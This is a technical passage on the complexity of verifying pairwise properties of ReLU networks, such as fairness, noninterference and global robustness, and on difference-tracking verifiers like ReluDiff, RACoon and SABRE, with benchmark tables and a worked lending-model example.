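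In the lending model, suppose the first ReLU is on and the second is off in the copy with s = 0, and both are on in the copy with s = 1. The scores are then 2x and 3x − 1. Only the applicant with s = 0 gets the loan if 2x ≥ 1 and 3x − 1 < 1, that is, when the income x satisfies 0.5 ≤ x < 2/3. The linear program for this one pattern finds the whole range of violations.

A violating pair can still serve as the certificate. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) cites a theorem that any solvable linear program has a solution of polynomial length. So if a violating pair exists, one of polynomial length exists too.

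A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other NP problem can be translated into it in polynomial time. Sälzer and Lange prove that finding an input that violates a linear requirement is NP-complete for ReLU networks, even with a single hidden layer. Proving that no such input exists is therefore co-NP-complete. This is the baseline for comparing properties of pairs of inputs.

### A logic puzzle inside a network

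Wurm proves that noninterference, monotonicity and counterfactual fairness (here the same as exact individual fairness) are co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. All three hardness proofs use the same small network, which encodes 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause is true.

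The network has one input z for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. From z it computes two values:

- for "a", the number 2(z − ½), cut off below at 0 and above at 1;
- for "not a", the number 2(½ − z), cut off in the same way.

At z = 1 these are 1 and 0, at z = 0 they are 0 and 1, and at z = ½ both are 0. For each clause, the network adds the three values that occur in it and caps the sum at 1. Adding up the results for all m clauses gives a number M(z). When every input is 0 or 1, M(z) is the number of true clauses. Other inputs never score higher than the 0-or-1 inputs they round to. The last neuron computes

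g(z) = ReLU(M(z) − (m − 1)).

Setting every input to ½ always gives g = 0. If some assignment makes all m clauses true, g equals 1 at that assignment, so g is not constant. If no assignment does, M never exceeds m − 1 and g is 0 everywhere. So g is constant exactly when the formula has no solution.

### Noninterference as network equivalence

Network equivalence is the question of whether two networks compute the same function. To turn noninterference into this question, Wurm splits the inputs of f into a public part p and a secret part q, adds a second secret q′, and defines

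N₁(p, q, q′) = f(p, q) and N₂(p, q, q′) = f(p, q′).

N₁ and N₂ each ignore a different one of the two secrets, so they agree on every input exactly when changing the secret never changes the output of f. In the lending model, with income public and s secret, N₁(0.6, 0, 1) is 1.2 and N₂(0.6, 0, 1) is 0.8, so the networks are not equivalent and the secret affects the score. An existing equivalence checker can therefore decide noninterference once someone has written code that duplicates the network and gives both copies the same public inputs.

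This shows that noninterference is no harder to check than equivalence, but it is still hard. If g is the network and every input is secret, noninterference requires g to be constant, which is true exactly when the formula has no solution. A fast checker for noninterference would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

### One extra input for monotonicity and fairness

For monotonicity, Wurm adds an input t between 0 and 1 and builds the network

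h(z, t) = ReLU(g(z) − t).

The network is monotone in t if h never falls as t rises. If the formula has no solution, g(z) is always 0, so h(z, t) = ReLU(−t) = 0 for every t and the network is monotone. If the formula has a solution z, then g(z) = 1, and h falls from 1 at t = 0 to 0 at t = 1. Deciding whether h is monotone in t therefore decides whether the formula has a solution.

Wurm credits the monotonicity result to an earlier paper, *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025), which studies rules that other software extracts from a trained network and proves that monotonicity rules are co-NP-complete. That proof also runs two copies in parallel, but its rules are more general, requiring that the output not fall from x to y whenever Ax ≤ Ay, for a matrix A that is part of the rule. The 2025 hardness argument doesn't specify A. It clearly works for A = 0, which relates every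 pair of inputs and so requires a constant output. But hardness of a general problem does not imply hardness of each special case. The gadget with t proves hardness for the case that matters for credit scoring, where one input rises and the others stay fixed.

The fairness proof uses t as the protected attribute and compares the network's outputs at t and 1 − t. Class 1 always scores 1, and class 2 scores 2 − 2u, where u = ReLU(g(z) + t − 1). If the formula has no solution, u is always 0 and the network always predicts class 2, with a score of 2 against 1. If it has a solution z, the network predicts class 2 for that z at t = 0, but at t = 1 the score for class 2 drops to 0 and the prediction changes to class 1. One protected input is enough to make the problem hard, because the verifier still has to search through all the unprotected inputs.

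Two other questions about pairs of inputs are co-NP-complete. The first comes from Wurm, who considers an attacker trying to reconstruct a model's input from its output, and asks whether all inputs with outputs in a given region lie within a distance δ of one another. The second is whether different inputs always produce different outputs. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) cite their earlier result that this second question is co-NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer.

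### Two copies square the number of cases

Two problems in the same complexity class can take very different amounts of time to solve. Complexity theory treats a translation that doubles the network as a small increase in size, but doubling the number of neurons squares a verifier's running time if that time is exponential in the number of neurons.

An unstable ReLU can be on or off, so a network with n of them has up to 2ⁿ activation patterns. Two copies of the network have up to 2²ⁿ. With 20 unstable ReLUs per copy, that is about a million patterns for one copy and 1.1 trillion for two. At a thousand patterns a second, checking them all would take about 17 minutes for one copy and 35 years for two.

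These figures are worst cases, and most patterns usually never occur. The four ReLUs in the lending model's product network have 16 conceivable patterns, but only two occur over ranges of income, one on each side of 0.5. Each pattern that occurs corresponds to a region of the input space where the network is linear. According to Froese and colleagues, the number of regions grows at most as fast as n^{(ℓ−1)d}, for d inputs and ℓ − 1 hidden layers of at most n neurons. Because the number of inputs is in the exponent, the bound depends heavily on how many inputs remain free once the two copies are linked.

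With one hidden layer, the largest possible number of regions is 1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k neurons out of n. For a network with three inputs and 20 hidden neurons, this gives:

| Question | Free inputs | Neurons | Patterns, at most | Regions, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A property of one run | 3 | 20 | 1 million | 1,351 |
| Exact fairness, two-valued protected attribute | 2 | 40 | 1.1 trillion | 821 |
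| Monotonicity in one input | 4 | 40 | 1.1 trillion | 102,091 |
| Global robustness | 6 | 40 | 1.1 trillion | 1,825,201 |

The fairness question has fewer regions than the single-run question because the protected attribute is fixed in each copy and the copies share every other input. In global robustness, both inputs can vary, and the maximum number of regions is 1,351 squared. Squaring is therefore a danger for global robustness but much less of one for exact fairness, provided that the verifier can discard impossible patterns with little computation.

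Froese and colleagues also show that listing the regions is essentially the best method in the worst case. Their proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time. The lower bound is for networks in general, whereas the two halves of a product network have the same weights, so the bound does not rule out faster methods that exploit this.

### A whole domain instead of a neighbourhood

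The number of unstable ReLUs depends on how widely the inputs can vary. In the lending model's product network, the four sums are 2x, x − 1, 2x − 1 and x. None of them changes sign for incomes between 0.55 and 0.65, so the network is linear there and the gap between the scores is 1 − x. Over all incomes from 0 to 1, the sum 2x − 1 changes sign, so one ReLU becomes unstable. If the query also lets s take any value between 0 and 1 in each copy, all four ReLUs are unstable.

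If each input can move by up to r from the centre of the input region, a first-layer neuron's sum can change by at most r times the sum of its weights' absolute values. Suppose a neuron has 100 inputs with weights of 0.1 or −0.1, and its sum at the centre is 1. For r = 0.01, the sum stays between 0.9 and 1.1, so the neuron is always on. If each input can take any value from 0 to 1, then r is 0.5 and the sum ranges from −4 to 6, so the neuron is unstable, meaning it can be on or off depending on the input. Neurons in later layers receive inputs that vary more, so they tend to become unstable too.

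Moving from a small neighbourhood to the whole domain can easily add more difficulty than the second copy does. Suppose that a network has 20 unstable ReLUs in a small neighbourhood and 200 over the whole domain. Over the whole domain, one copy has up to 2²⁰⁰ activation patterns, or about 10⁶⁰, and two copies have up to about 10¹²⁰. The larger domain multiplies the exponent by ten, while the second copy only doubles it.

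*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) proves that verifying local robustness and verifying global robustness with a tolerance on the outputs are both co-NP-complete, so complexity class does not distinguish the two problems. Some properties of single runs also require covering the whole domain, such as the property that the lending score never exceeds 2. But a question about one run can often be restricted to a neighbourhood of some input of interest, whereas a guarantee of fairness for all applicants has no such input to focus on.

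### Whether a tolerance adds an alternation

A formula that switches between "for all" and "there exists" can belong to a higher complexity class. Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985 that, for formulas built from addition and linear inequalities over the real numbers, the number of switches determines the formula's level in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes with NP and co-NP at the first level. Wurm applies this theorem to ReLU networks, which one can write as formulas of this kind.

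One switch between "there exists" and "for all" puts a problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. For formulas that begin with "there exists", *Modelling Network Resilience* (2026) defines this level as the problems solvable in NP with a subroutine that answers any NP question in a single step. Detecting backdoor triggers built from a finite set of values is complete for this class, so no complete backdoor scanner can work with only polynomially many calls to an ordinary verifier unless the hierarchy collapses, which most theorists doubt.

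Wurm argues that the more practical version of noninterference, which only limits how much the output depends on the secret, costs one such switch. The formula behind this claim compares two populations of inputs, A₁ and A₂:

∀x ∈ A₁ ∃x′ ∈ A₂: d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ δ,

and the same with the populations swapped. In words, every output that one population can produce lies within δ of some output that the other can produce. Wurm proves that this problem is in the second level, but only conjectures that it is complete for it.

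The tolerance δ is not what introduces "there exists", though. One can add it directly to the noninterference formula:

∀x, x′: x_P = x′_P → d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ δ.

The problem stays in co-NP because both quantifiers are still "for all" and a violating pair is still a certificate that can be checked with two runs. It is also co-NP-hard, by the same argument as before, using the 3-SAT network g with all inputs secret and δ = ½. If the formula has a solution, g takes the values 0 and 1, which differ by more than ½. Otherwise g is always 0. The extra quantifier switch comes from comparing sets of outputs instead of pairs.

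Earlier results support this. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) contains a proof that it is co-NP-complete to decide whether two ReLU networks always give outputs within a tolerance of each other. Applied to N₁ and N₂, that is noninterference with a tolerance. (The proof shared the flaw about infinitely many digits, and *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) describes how to repair it with Sälzer and Lange's on-off patterns.)

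Wurm's 2024 result on global robustness has the same form. The proof adds a limited shift to x to get x′, runs a copy of the network on each, and outputs ReLU(|difference| − δ) for each score. The network is globally robust exactly when all these outputs are always 0. (The printed formula for the shift reaches only ε/2 in each direction, not ε, but doubling one weight fixes this.) Wurm's 2026 paper treats the Lipschitz version of individual fairness as an instance of this global robustness problem, which shows that a property with a tolerance can stay at the first level.

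The lending model passes the population test but can fail the pairwise test. As income rises from 0 to 1, the scores cover every value from 0 to 2 whether s = 0 or s = 1, so the model passes the population test even with δ = 0. But two applicants with an income of 0.5 and different values of s get scores of 1 and 0.5, so the model fails the pairwise test for every δ below 0.5. If both populations contain the same public inputs, the pairwise test is at least as strict as the population test, because for each x one can choose the x′ with the same public part.

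Wurm lists an open problem: whether any specification between exact noninterference and the population test is both meaningful for trained models and decidable at the first level. For secrets and protected attributes, the pairwise tolerance is a good candidate. The population test is still useful when inputs have no natural partners, as when an auditor compares members of a training set with non-members.

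Even then, the test ignores how often each output occurs, so it guarantees less than Wurm suggests. Wurm writes that an adversary who sees only the outputs cannot separate the populations by more than δ, whatever its computing power. Suppose the two groups are equally large and incomes in both are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The lender refuses half the applicants with s = 0 and two thirds of those with s = 1, so someone who learns that an applicant was refused can infer s = 1 with 57% probability.

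### Rounding, smooth activations and uncertain weights

Deployed networks round their calculations, but Alsmann and colleagues prove that verification with linear specifications remains NP-complete in finite-precision arithmetic. They trace the common belief that rounding puts the problem in a harder class, PSPACE, to a misreading of a 2021 paper. The complexity rises to PSPACE only when the specification can refer to individual bits and the number of bits is a separate part of the input, written as an ordinary number. For a network already stored in a fixed format, the certificate is even simpler than before, because each input has a known number of bits.

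Smooth activation functions make a bigger difference. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) shows that an algorithm for exact verification of networks with sigmoid and similar activations exists if and only if there is an algorithm to decide all statements about real numbers that use addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Whether there is one is Tarski's exponential function problem, which has been open since the 1950s. *Verisig* (2018) proves that exact verification is possible for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, under mild assumptions about the weights. If a small error in the output is acceptable, verification is NP-complete again, which is a good reason for sigmoid verifiers to work with a tolerance.

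Uncertain weights make verification harder for another reason, which is that they can multiply one another. Analogue chips store weights imprecisely, and memory faults can change them, so we may want to know whether a network stays safe for all weights within some range. Suppose an input of 1 passes through two neurons with unknown weights v and q. The output is qv, a product of two unknowns, which a linear program cannot express. Wurm proves that finding weights and an input that lead to a forbidden output is as hard as deciding whether any system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. This holds even if the ranges are very narrow, and even for networks without ReLUs, for which ordinary verification takes polynomial time. The proof uses weights that occur in two places, as weights in convolutional layers do. Checking whether a network stays fair for every weight within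 its hardware's tolerance also involves products of unknown weights.

Random changes to the weights have a different effect, because the verifier then faces one fixed network. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that verifying properties of single runs remains hard after a little random noise is added to the weights. The proof adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight of a 3-SAT network. It uses formulas in which either all m clauses can be true together or at most nine tenths can, and telling these cases apart is still NP-hard. The network's highest output differs between the two cases by at least m/30, and the noise is so small that it changes the verdict with a probability of at most e^{−m/8}. An exact verifier that ran in polynomial time on average after such noise, whatever the original network, would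 therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP.

The theorem covers networks built to be hard, and Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are usually hard. Exact noninterference would behave differently under such noise, since nearly any secret input wired into the network would gain some influence on the output. A few random pairs of inputs would then often be enough to refute it, which is another reason to specify a tolerance.

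## Tracking the difference between two runs

Since 2020, several verifiers have avoided much of the precision loss from bounding the two copies of a network separately by tracking the difference between the copies neuron by neuron. That difference is often small, or even constant, where the values themselves vary widely.

### Three bounds on the same gap

The lending score, ReLU(2x − s) + ReLU(x + s − 1), changes by at most 0.5 when s changes and the income x stays the same. A verifier that works with separate intervals computes the following for incomes between 0 and 1:

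| | Sum, s = 0 | Output, s = 0 | Sum, s = 1 | Output, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 2x: 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 2x − 1: −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Second neuron | x − 1: −1 to 0 | 0 | x: 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Score | | 0 to 2 | | 0 to 2 |

Subtracting one score range from the other gives −2 to 2, the loose bound found earlier.

We now subtract before applying the ReLUs. The first neuron's sums are 2x and 2x − 1, which differ by 1 at every income. The second neuron's sums are x − 1 and x, which differ by −1. A ReLU can shrink a difference but can't enlarge it or reverse its sign. The first neuron's outputs therefore differ by 0 to 1, and the second neuron's by −1 to 0. Adding the two ranges gives −1 to 1, so the gap is at most 1.

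This is still twice the true value, because the addition treats the two neurons as unrelated. The first neuron contributes its full 1 only at incomes of 0.5 or more, while the second contributes 0 only at an income of 0. Splitting the incomes at 0.5 and keeping each bound as a formula in x (a symbolic bound) removes the error:

- For x from 0 to 0.5, the first neuron outputs 2x and 0, a difference of 2x. The second outputs 0 and x, a difference of −x. The gap is 2x − x = x, which lies between 0 and 0.5.
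- For x from 0.5 to 1, the first neuron outputs 2x and 2x − 1, a difference of 1. The second again contributes −x. The gap is 1 − x, which also lies between 0 and 0.5.

(A linear program that shares x between the copies gets 0.5 without a split. ReLU(2x − 1) is at least 0 and at least 2x − 1, so the gap is at most x and at most 1 − x. With more layers, though, sharing only the input stops being enough.)

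### The rule for a single neuron

Let z be a neuron's weighted sum in one run and z + d its weighted sum in the other. The difference is d before the ReLU and D = ReLU(z + d) − ReLU(z) after it. A difference-tracking verifier keeps variables for d and D at every neuron and works through the network layer by layer.

Linear layers are easy. Each sum is a weighted total of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, and the constant cancels when we subtract, so

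d = Σ wᵢDᵢ,

where the Dᵢ are the differences arriving from the previous layer. If the weights are 2 and −1 and both incoming differences lie within ±0.1, then d lies within ±0.3.

At the ReLU, D always lies between 0 and d, because the function's slope is either 0 or 1. On a graph with d across and D upwards, the possible points fill two triangles that touch at the origin, like a bow tie. A linear program can't represent that shape, so the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. Suppose d ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive. The bow tie's upper edge follows D = 0 up to the origin and D = d after it, so the tightest line above it joins (l, 0) to (u, u). The lower edge follows D = d up to the origin and D = 0 after it, so the tightest line below it joins (l, l) to (u, 0). Written out,

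l(u − d)/(u − l) ≤ D ≤ u(d − l)/(u − l).

*Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding* (Wang, Huang and Zhu, 2022) introduced these lines for pairs of inputs. The lines add some slack, since they allow the two outputs to differ by up to −lu/(u − l) when d = 0, although the outputs must then be equal. For a range of ±0.15, this difference is at most 0.075.

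Bounds on the individual runs often make the lines unnecessary. If the neuron is on in both runs, D = d exactly, and if it is off in both, D = 0. If z is never negative but z + d can have either sign, then

D = max(z + d, 0) − z = max(d, −z).

For the lending model's first neuron, changing s from 0 to 1 gives z = 2x and d = −1. The neuron's output falls by 2x for incomes below 0.5 and by 1 for incomes of 0.5 or more. In each run, a neuron can be always on, always off or unstable, so there are nine combinations across the two runs. The straight lines matter most when the neuron is unstable in both.

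### From compressed networks to pairs of inputs

Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, developed the nine cases for a related problem called differential verification, where one compares two slightly different networks on the same input. An engineer might want to know how far a compressed network can stray from the original. The differences then come from the weights. If a weight changes from w to w′ and the value it multiplies changes from y to y′, the product changes by

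w′y′ − wy = w′(y′ − y) + (w′ − w)y.

The first term carries forward the existing difference, and the second adds a new one. When both runs use the same network, the second term is zero, so all the differences start at the input.

To show why existing tools were unsuitable, Paulsen and colleagues tried using them to prove that a network equals itself. ReluVal, which computes symbolic intervals, timed out after several hours. DeepPoly, which uses linear bounds and does no splitting, could not prove it however long it ran. ReluDiff proved it in under a second because every difference is zero from the start.

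When its bounds are too loose, ReluDiff halves the range of one input and tries again. It picks the input for which the width of the range, multiplied by a bound on how strongly the input affects the difference between the networks, is largest. An input that strongly affects both networks in the same way is a poor choice. In tests by Paulsen and colleagues on 42 networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, ReluDiff took 47 seconds in total to check one property, using about 66,000 subregions, while ReluVal took more than six hours and used 66 million. Over all 842 problems, ReluDiff proved 745 and no other tool proved more than 413. It did worse on a digit classifier with 4,096 hidden neurons, where it proved only 22 of 100 problems that let every pixel vary by three grey levels.

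Wang and colleagues applied the same idea to global robustness, using two copies of one network and difference variables connecting every pair of matching neurons. They illustrate the gain on a network with two inputs, a and b, each between −1 and 1. The hidden neurons compute ReLU(a + 0.5b) and ReLU(−0.5a + b), and the output neuron subtracts the second value from the first and applies ReLU to the result. The problem is to find how much the output can change if each input moves by at most 0.1.

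With difference variables, each hidden sum changes by at most 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.15, and so does each hidden output. The output's sum, and therefore the output, changes by at most 0.3. The true maximum is 0.2, which occurs where every unit is on and the output equals 1.5a − 0.5b. The straight-line relaxation tightens the bound from 0.3 to 0.275. Without difference variables, the verifier only has a range of 0 to 1.5 for each copy's output, so its bound on the change is 1.5, which is 7.5 times the true maximum.

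A linear program that links the copies only at the input does little better. Wang and colleagues report a range of −2.85 to 1.5, which can't be right because the same program keeps each copy's output between 0 and 1.44. Solving the program by hand gives a change of about 1.34, nearly seven times the true change.

For larger networks, Wang and colleagues bound a few layers at a time and treat the neurons with the most slack exactly. They compared this with two exact methods on networks that predict a car's fuel consumption. On the network with 64 hidden neurons, neither exact method finished within 24 hours, while theirs took 50 seconds. On the smaller networks, where the exact answer is known, their bounds were 13% to 40% too high. Their largest digit classifier, with 5,824 hidden neurons, took three and a half hours to analyze. For pixel changes of up to 2/255, they proved that one of its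 scores can change by at most 1.52. The largest change their attack found was 0.52, so the true maximum is between the two.

Wang and colleagues also used such a bound in a safety argument for a simulated car that follows another and estimates the distance between them from camera images. They proved that image disturbances of up to 2/255 change the estimate by at most 0.057. Adding the network's ordinary error of 0.073 gives 0.130, and the controller stays safe for errors up to 0.14. But 0.073 is only the largest error in their dataset, so the full argument is not a proof. In simulation, no run became unsafe at the assumed disturbance, but about 17% did at five times that level.

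### One perturbation for many images

Some properties relate more than two runs. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single change that causes errors on many inputs when added to all of them. Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, consider it a more realistic threat than an attack tailored to each input. Their verifier, RACoon, takes k images and computes a guaranteed minimum for the fraction that the network still classifies correctly when any one perturbation of limited size is added to all of them.

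Checking the images one at a time can greatly underestimate how many will be classified correctly under a shared perturbation. Suppose the perturbation is a single number δ between −1 and 1, and an image is classified correctly as long as its margin, the lead of the right class, is not negative. If two images have margins 0.5 + δ and 0.5 − δ, an attacker can fool the first with δ = −1 and the second with δ = 1, so separate checks certify neither. But the margins average 0.5 for every δ, so at least one is always positive and no single δ fools both.

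RACoon looks for such averages automatically. For each image i it computes a linear lower bound on the margin, aᵢ + Lᵢ·δ, where aᵢ is the bound with no perturbation and Lᵢ lists the effect of each pixel. It then gives the images weights λᵢ that are non-negative and add up to 1. If no pixel changes by more than ε, the weighted average of the margins is at least

Σᵢ λᵢaᵢ − ε Σⱼ |Σᵢ λᵢLᵢ[j]|,

where j runs over the pixels. If this number is non-negative, no perturbation fools all the images together. In the example, equal weights make the pixel effects cancel, and the formula gives 0.5.

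The linear bounds are adjustable because any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a lower bound for an unstable ReLU, and each choice of α leads to a different Lᵢ. Earlier tools tuned α separately for each image. RACoon tunes the slopes and the weights together by gradient ascent, so the bound for one image can be slightly worse if that makes its pixel effects cancel those of another. The result is sound even if the search stops early, because every choice of slopes and weights gives a valid bound.

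With k images there are 2ᵏ − 1 possible groups, too many to tune one by one. RACoon first removes the images that an ordinary verifier can certify alone. From the rest it picks at most about ten that came closest to certification, and tunes the bounds jointly for small groups of these. A final optimisation combines all the bounds to find the largest number of images that one perturbation could make the network misclassify. For example, if no single perturbation can make the network misclassify two of three images, the network always classifies at least two of them correctly.

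Banerjee and Singh compared RACoon with separate checks and with an earlier method that links the runs only at the input. The table gives the accuracy each method could guarantee, averaged over ten random sets of 20 digits (MNIST) or 10 small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). In "robust" training, the developers optimised the network against computed bounds.

| Network | Perturbation | Separate checks | Linked at input | RACoon |
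|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard training | 0.08 | 38.5% | 48.0% | 54.0% |
| MNIST, robust training | 0.13 | 74.5% | 75.0% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-10, standard training | 1/255 | 52.0% | 55.0% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10, robust training | 6/255 | 17.0% | 17.0% | 39.0% |

Each set took between two and eight seconds with RACoon. Banerjee and Singh also ran it on up to 50 images at once.

RaVeN, an earlier verifier from the same group, tracks the differences between runs directly. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* that it combines the straight-line relaxation of Wang and colleagues with the case distinctions for individual neurons, and keeps its bounds symbolic. Doing this at every layer for many runs takes a lot of computation, so RACoon replaced it for universal perturbations, but RaVeN is still a natural choice for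 pairs of runs.

Neither RaVeN nor RACoon splits a problem when its bounds are too loose. Suresh, Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit*, added branch and bound, which splits a problem into cases and bounds each until all are settled. RABBit uses two strategies and combines their results. The first splits ReLUs across all the copies and repeats the joint tuning in every case. This gives tight bounds, but the cases for each image multiply, so a budget of 10,000 cases for four images allows only about ten per image (10⁴ = 10,000). The second tunes jointly once, fixes the resulting linear bounds, and then splits each image's run separately, so the same budget allows 2,500 cases per image. Suresh and colleagues report that the combination is more precise than either strategy alone.

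### Splitting on the sign of a difference

RABBit splits on whether an individual neuron is on or off. Fukuda and colleagues' verifier, SABRE, splits on whether d is positive or negative, which tells us which run gives the neuron the larger sum. Each case then contains only one triangle of the bow tie. A linear program can represent that triangle exactly, so the slack at that neuron disappears.

SABRE begins with RaVeN's bounds. If they don't prove the property, the linear program produces a candidate violating pair, and SABRE runs the network on it. A real violation ends the search. Otherwise SABRE picks a neuron, creates the cases d ≤ 0 and d ≥ 0, and bounds each one. (Global robustness treats the two inputs alike, so swapping them turns one of these cases into the other. At the very first split, a verifier could therefore skip one of them, but the published algorithm checks both.)

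Trying every neuron in a network would mean solving thousands of linear programs. SABRE instead uses the linear program's dual, a companion problem whose value bounds the output gap and is a sum with terms for each neuron. A neuron's main term is roughly its slack multiplied by its influence on the output, which SABRE finds by passing weights backwards through the network. Suppose one neuron has a difference range of ±0.1 and an influence of 3, and another has a range of ±0.4 and an influence of 0.5. Their slacks are 0.05 and 0.2, so removing the slack improves the bound by about 0.15 for the first and 0.10 for the second, which makes the neuron with the narrower range the better choice. The full estimate also includes changes in the terms for the individual runs, and it takes constant time per neuron because all the numbers are already available.

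Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 global robustness problems. ACAS Xu is a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, GTSRB consists of photographs of German traffic signs, and the two MNIST networks are fully connected (F) and convolutional (C). The table's last four columns count problems solved beyond those RaVeN solved. Two of the competing methods split individual neurons. One chooses them by a standard estimate for single runs, and the other uses SABRE's dual. The third method splits on differences chosen at random.

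| Dataset | Neurons | Problems | RaVeN | Individual, single-run estimate | Individual, dual estimate | Difference, random | SABRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | +12 | +9 | +44 | +67 |
| MNIST-F | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | +23 | +27 | +44 | +54 |
| MNIST-C | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | +6 | +8 | +11 | +27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | +28 | +31 | +8 | +23 |
| GTSRB | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | +24 | +23 | +9 | +33 |
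| Total | | 817 | 115 | +93 | +98 | +116 | +204 |

On ACAS Xu and both MNIST networks, even random difference splits solved more problems than carefully chosen individual ones, so the kind of split matters there at least as much as the choice of neuron. On GTSRB, the choice matters more, because random splits added 9 solved problems and SABRE's added 33. The single-run estimate represents RABBit's way of splitting in this comparison, which doesn't include RABBit because it targets universal perturbations.

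Even with SABRE, 498 of the 817 problems were still unsolved at the time limit, which ranged from 7 minutes for ACAS Xu to 2 hours for the hardest image problems.

### Why CIFAR-10 reverses the result

On CIFAR-10, the two methods that split individual neurons each solved more problems overall than SABRE, but the result depended on how far apart the two images could be. At a distance of 1/256 per pixel, SABRE solved 5 additional problems and the other methods solved 16 each. At 2/256, SABRE added 10 and the others added 8 and 11. At 3/256, SABRE added 8 and the others added 4 each.

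The formula for the slack explains part of this. The slack shrinks in proportion to the range of d, so a difference split has little to remove when the inputs are very close. The remaining uncertainty is whether the neuron is on, which a difference split doesn't determine, so D can still be anything from 0 to d. Splitting the individual neuron in both copies does determine this, but can take up to four cases instead of two. Fukuda and colleagues also point out that the CIFAR-10 network has far more unstable ReLUs than the other image networks, which may be why only this dataset shows the reversal. However, these tests don't isolate the effect of distance, because the problems with larger distances also cover larger sets of images and have longer time limits.

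A separate experiment varied how many inputs could change. When one input in eight could change, all the methods solved about 40 of the 45 problems. When every input could change, SABRE solved 24 and the others solved 15 and 17. Between these two settings, the average number of unstable ReLUs in the two copies rose from 17 to 406 out of 2,068. SABRE can therefore do well with many unstable ReLUs, and their number alone doesn't explain the CIFAR-10 results.

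Fukuda and colleagues acknowledge that SABRE is also incomplete. It can settle the sign of every difference and still fail to prove a true property. In the lending model, for example, the neurons' sums always differ by 1 and −1, so both signs are known from the start and SABRE has nothing to split. Further progress has to come from the individual neurons or from splitting the incomes. Combining both kinds of split would be the obvious remedy, but Fukuda and colleagues leave it to future work because it is unclear when to switch between them.

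### What "global" covers, and at what size

SABRE's image problems are global only in a limited sense. Both images in a pair can vary, but only within a box around one seed image, where each pixel differs from the seed by at most a fixed amount. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, this amount is between 2/256 and 12/256 of the brightness range. The property doesn't cover pairs outside the box. For a 784-pixel MNIST image, the largest box contains less than one part in 10⁸⁰⁰ of all possible images, so covering the whole domain would take far too many boxes.

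The boxes are small even relative to the distances tested. The two most distant images in a box are only four, six or eight times as far apart as the property allows. Over the full brightness range, with a permitted distance of 1/256, that ratio would be 256.

Neuron counts are therefore a poor guide to progress unless one also asks what the proof covers:

| Work | Largest network | Inputs covered | Result on that network |
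|---|---|---|---|
| Paulsen and colleagues | 4,096 hidden neurons | images within 3 grey levels of a test image | 22 of 100 proved |
| Wang and colleagues | 5,824 hidden neurons | the entire input domain | bounds up to 3 times the worst change found |
| Fukuda and colleagues | 9,518 neurons | images within 12/256 of a seed image | 50 of 156 solved |

Wang and colleagues have the widest coverage, but their task is easier because they report whatever bound they can prove, whereas SABRE has to prove a bound fixed in advance.

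Local robustness verification is still better developed than pair verification. Kaulen and colleagues report that eight teams entered the 2025 verification competition, which had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. Fukuda and colleagues took their datasets from that competition's standard benchmarks, which mostly test local robustness. On these datasets, pair verification in 2026 can at least attempt networks of several thousand neurons, as local verification does. But because it has to handle a second input, it is limited to small boxes, runs slowly and leaves many problems unsolved. In 2024, Banerjee and Singh wrote that deterministic verifiers of either kind did not scale to networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs.

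A proof over the whole domain is a more realistic aim when a network has few inputs. Lending and hiring models tend to have far fewer inputs than an image has pixels, and ACAS Xu has only five. The ACAS Xu problems cover the operating ranges from the original benchmark instead of a box around one point. RaVeN and SABRE together solved 109 of those 230 problems, in networks of about 300 neurons.

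## Proving individual fairness

Exact individual fairness is easier to check than other properties of pairs, because most protected attributes have few values. A verifier can take a group of people defined by their other attributes, such as everyone with an income between 0.7 and 0.8, and bound the network's output once for each value of the protected attribute. If all the bounds fall on the same side of the decision threshold, the network treats everyone in the group fairly. Otherwise the verifier splits the group and checks each part.

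### Sorting the lending model's applicants

The lending model approves a loan when the score is at least 1. Suppose a verifier starts with all incomes x from 0 to 1 and halves every interval it can't settle. After four rounds of halving, it has the following results:

| Incomes | Score, s = 0 | Score, s = 1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4375 | 0 to 0.875 | 0 to 0.4375 | fair: both refused |
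| 0.4375 to 0.5 | 0.875 to 1 | 0.4375 to 0.5 | undecided |
| 0.5 to 0.625 | 1 to 1.25 | 0.5 to 0.875 | unfair: only s = 0 approved |
| 0.625 to 0.6875 | 1.25 to 1.375 | 0.875 to 1.0625 | undecided |
| 0.6875 to 1 | 1.375 to 2 | 1.0625 to 2 | fair: both approved |

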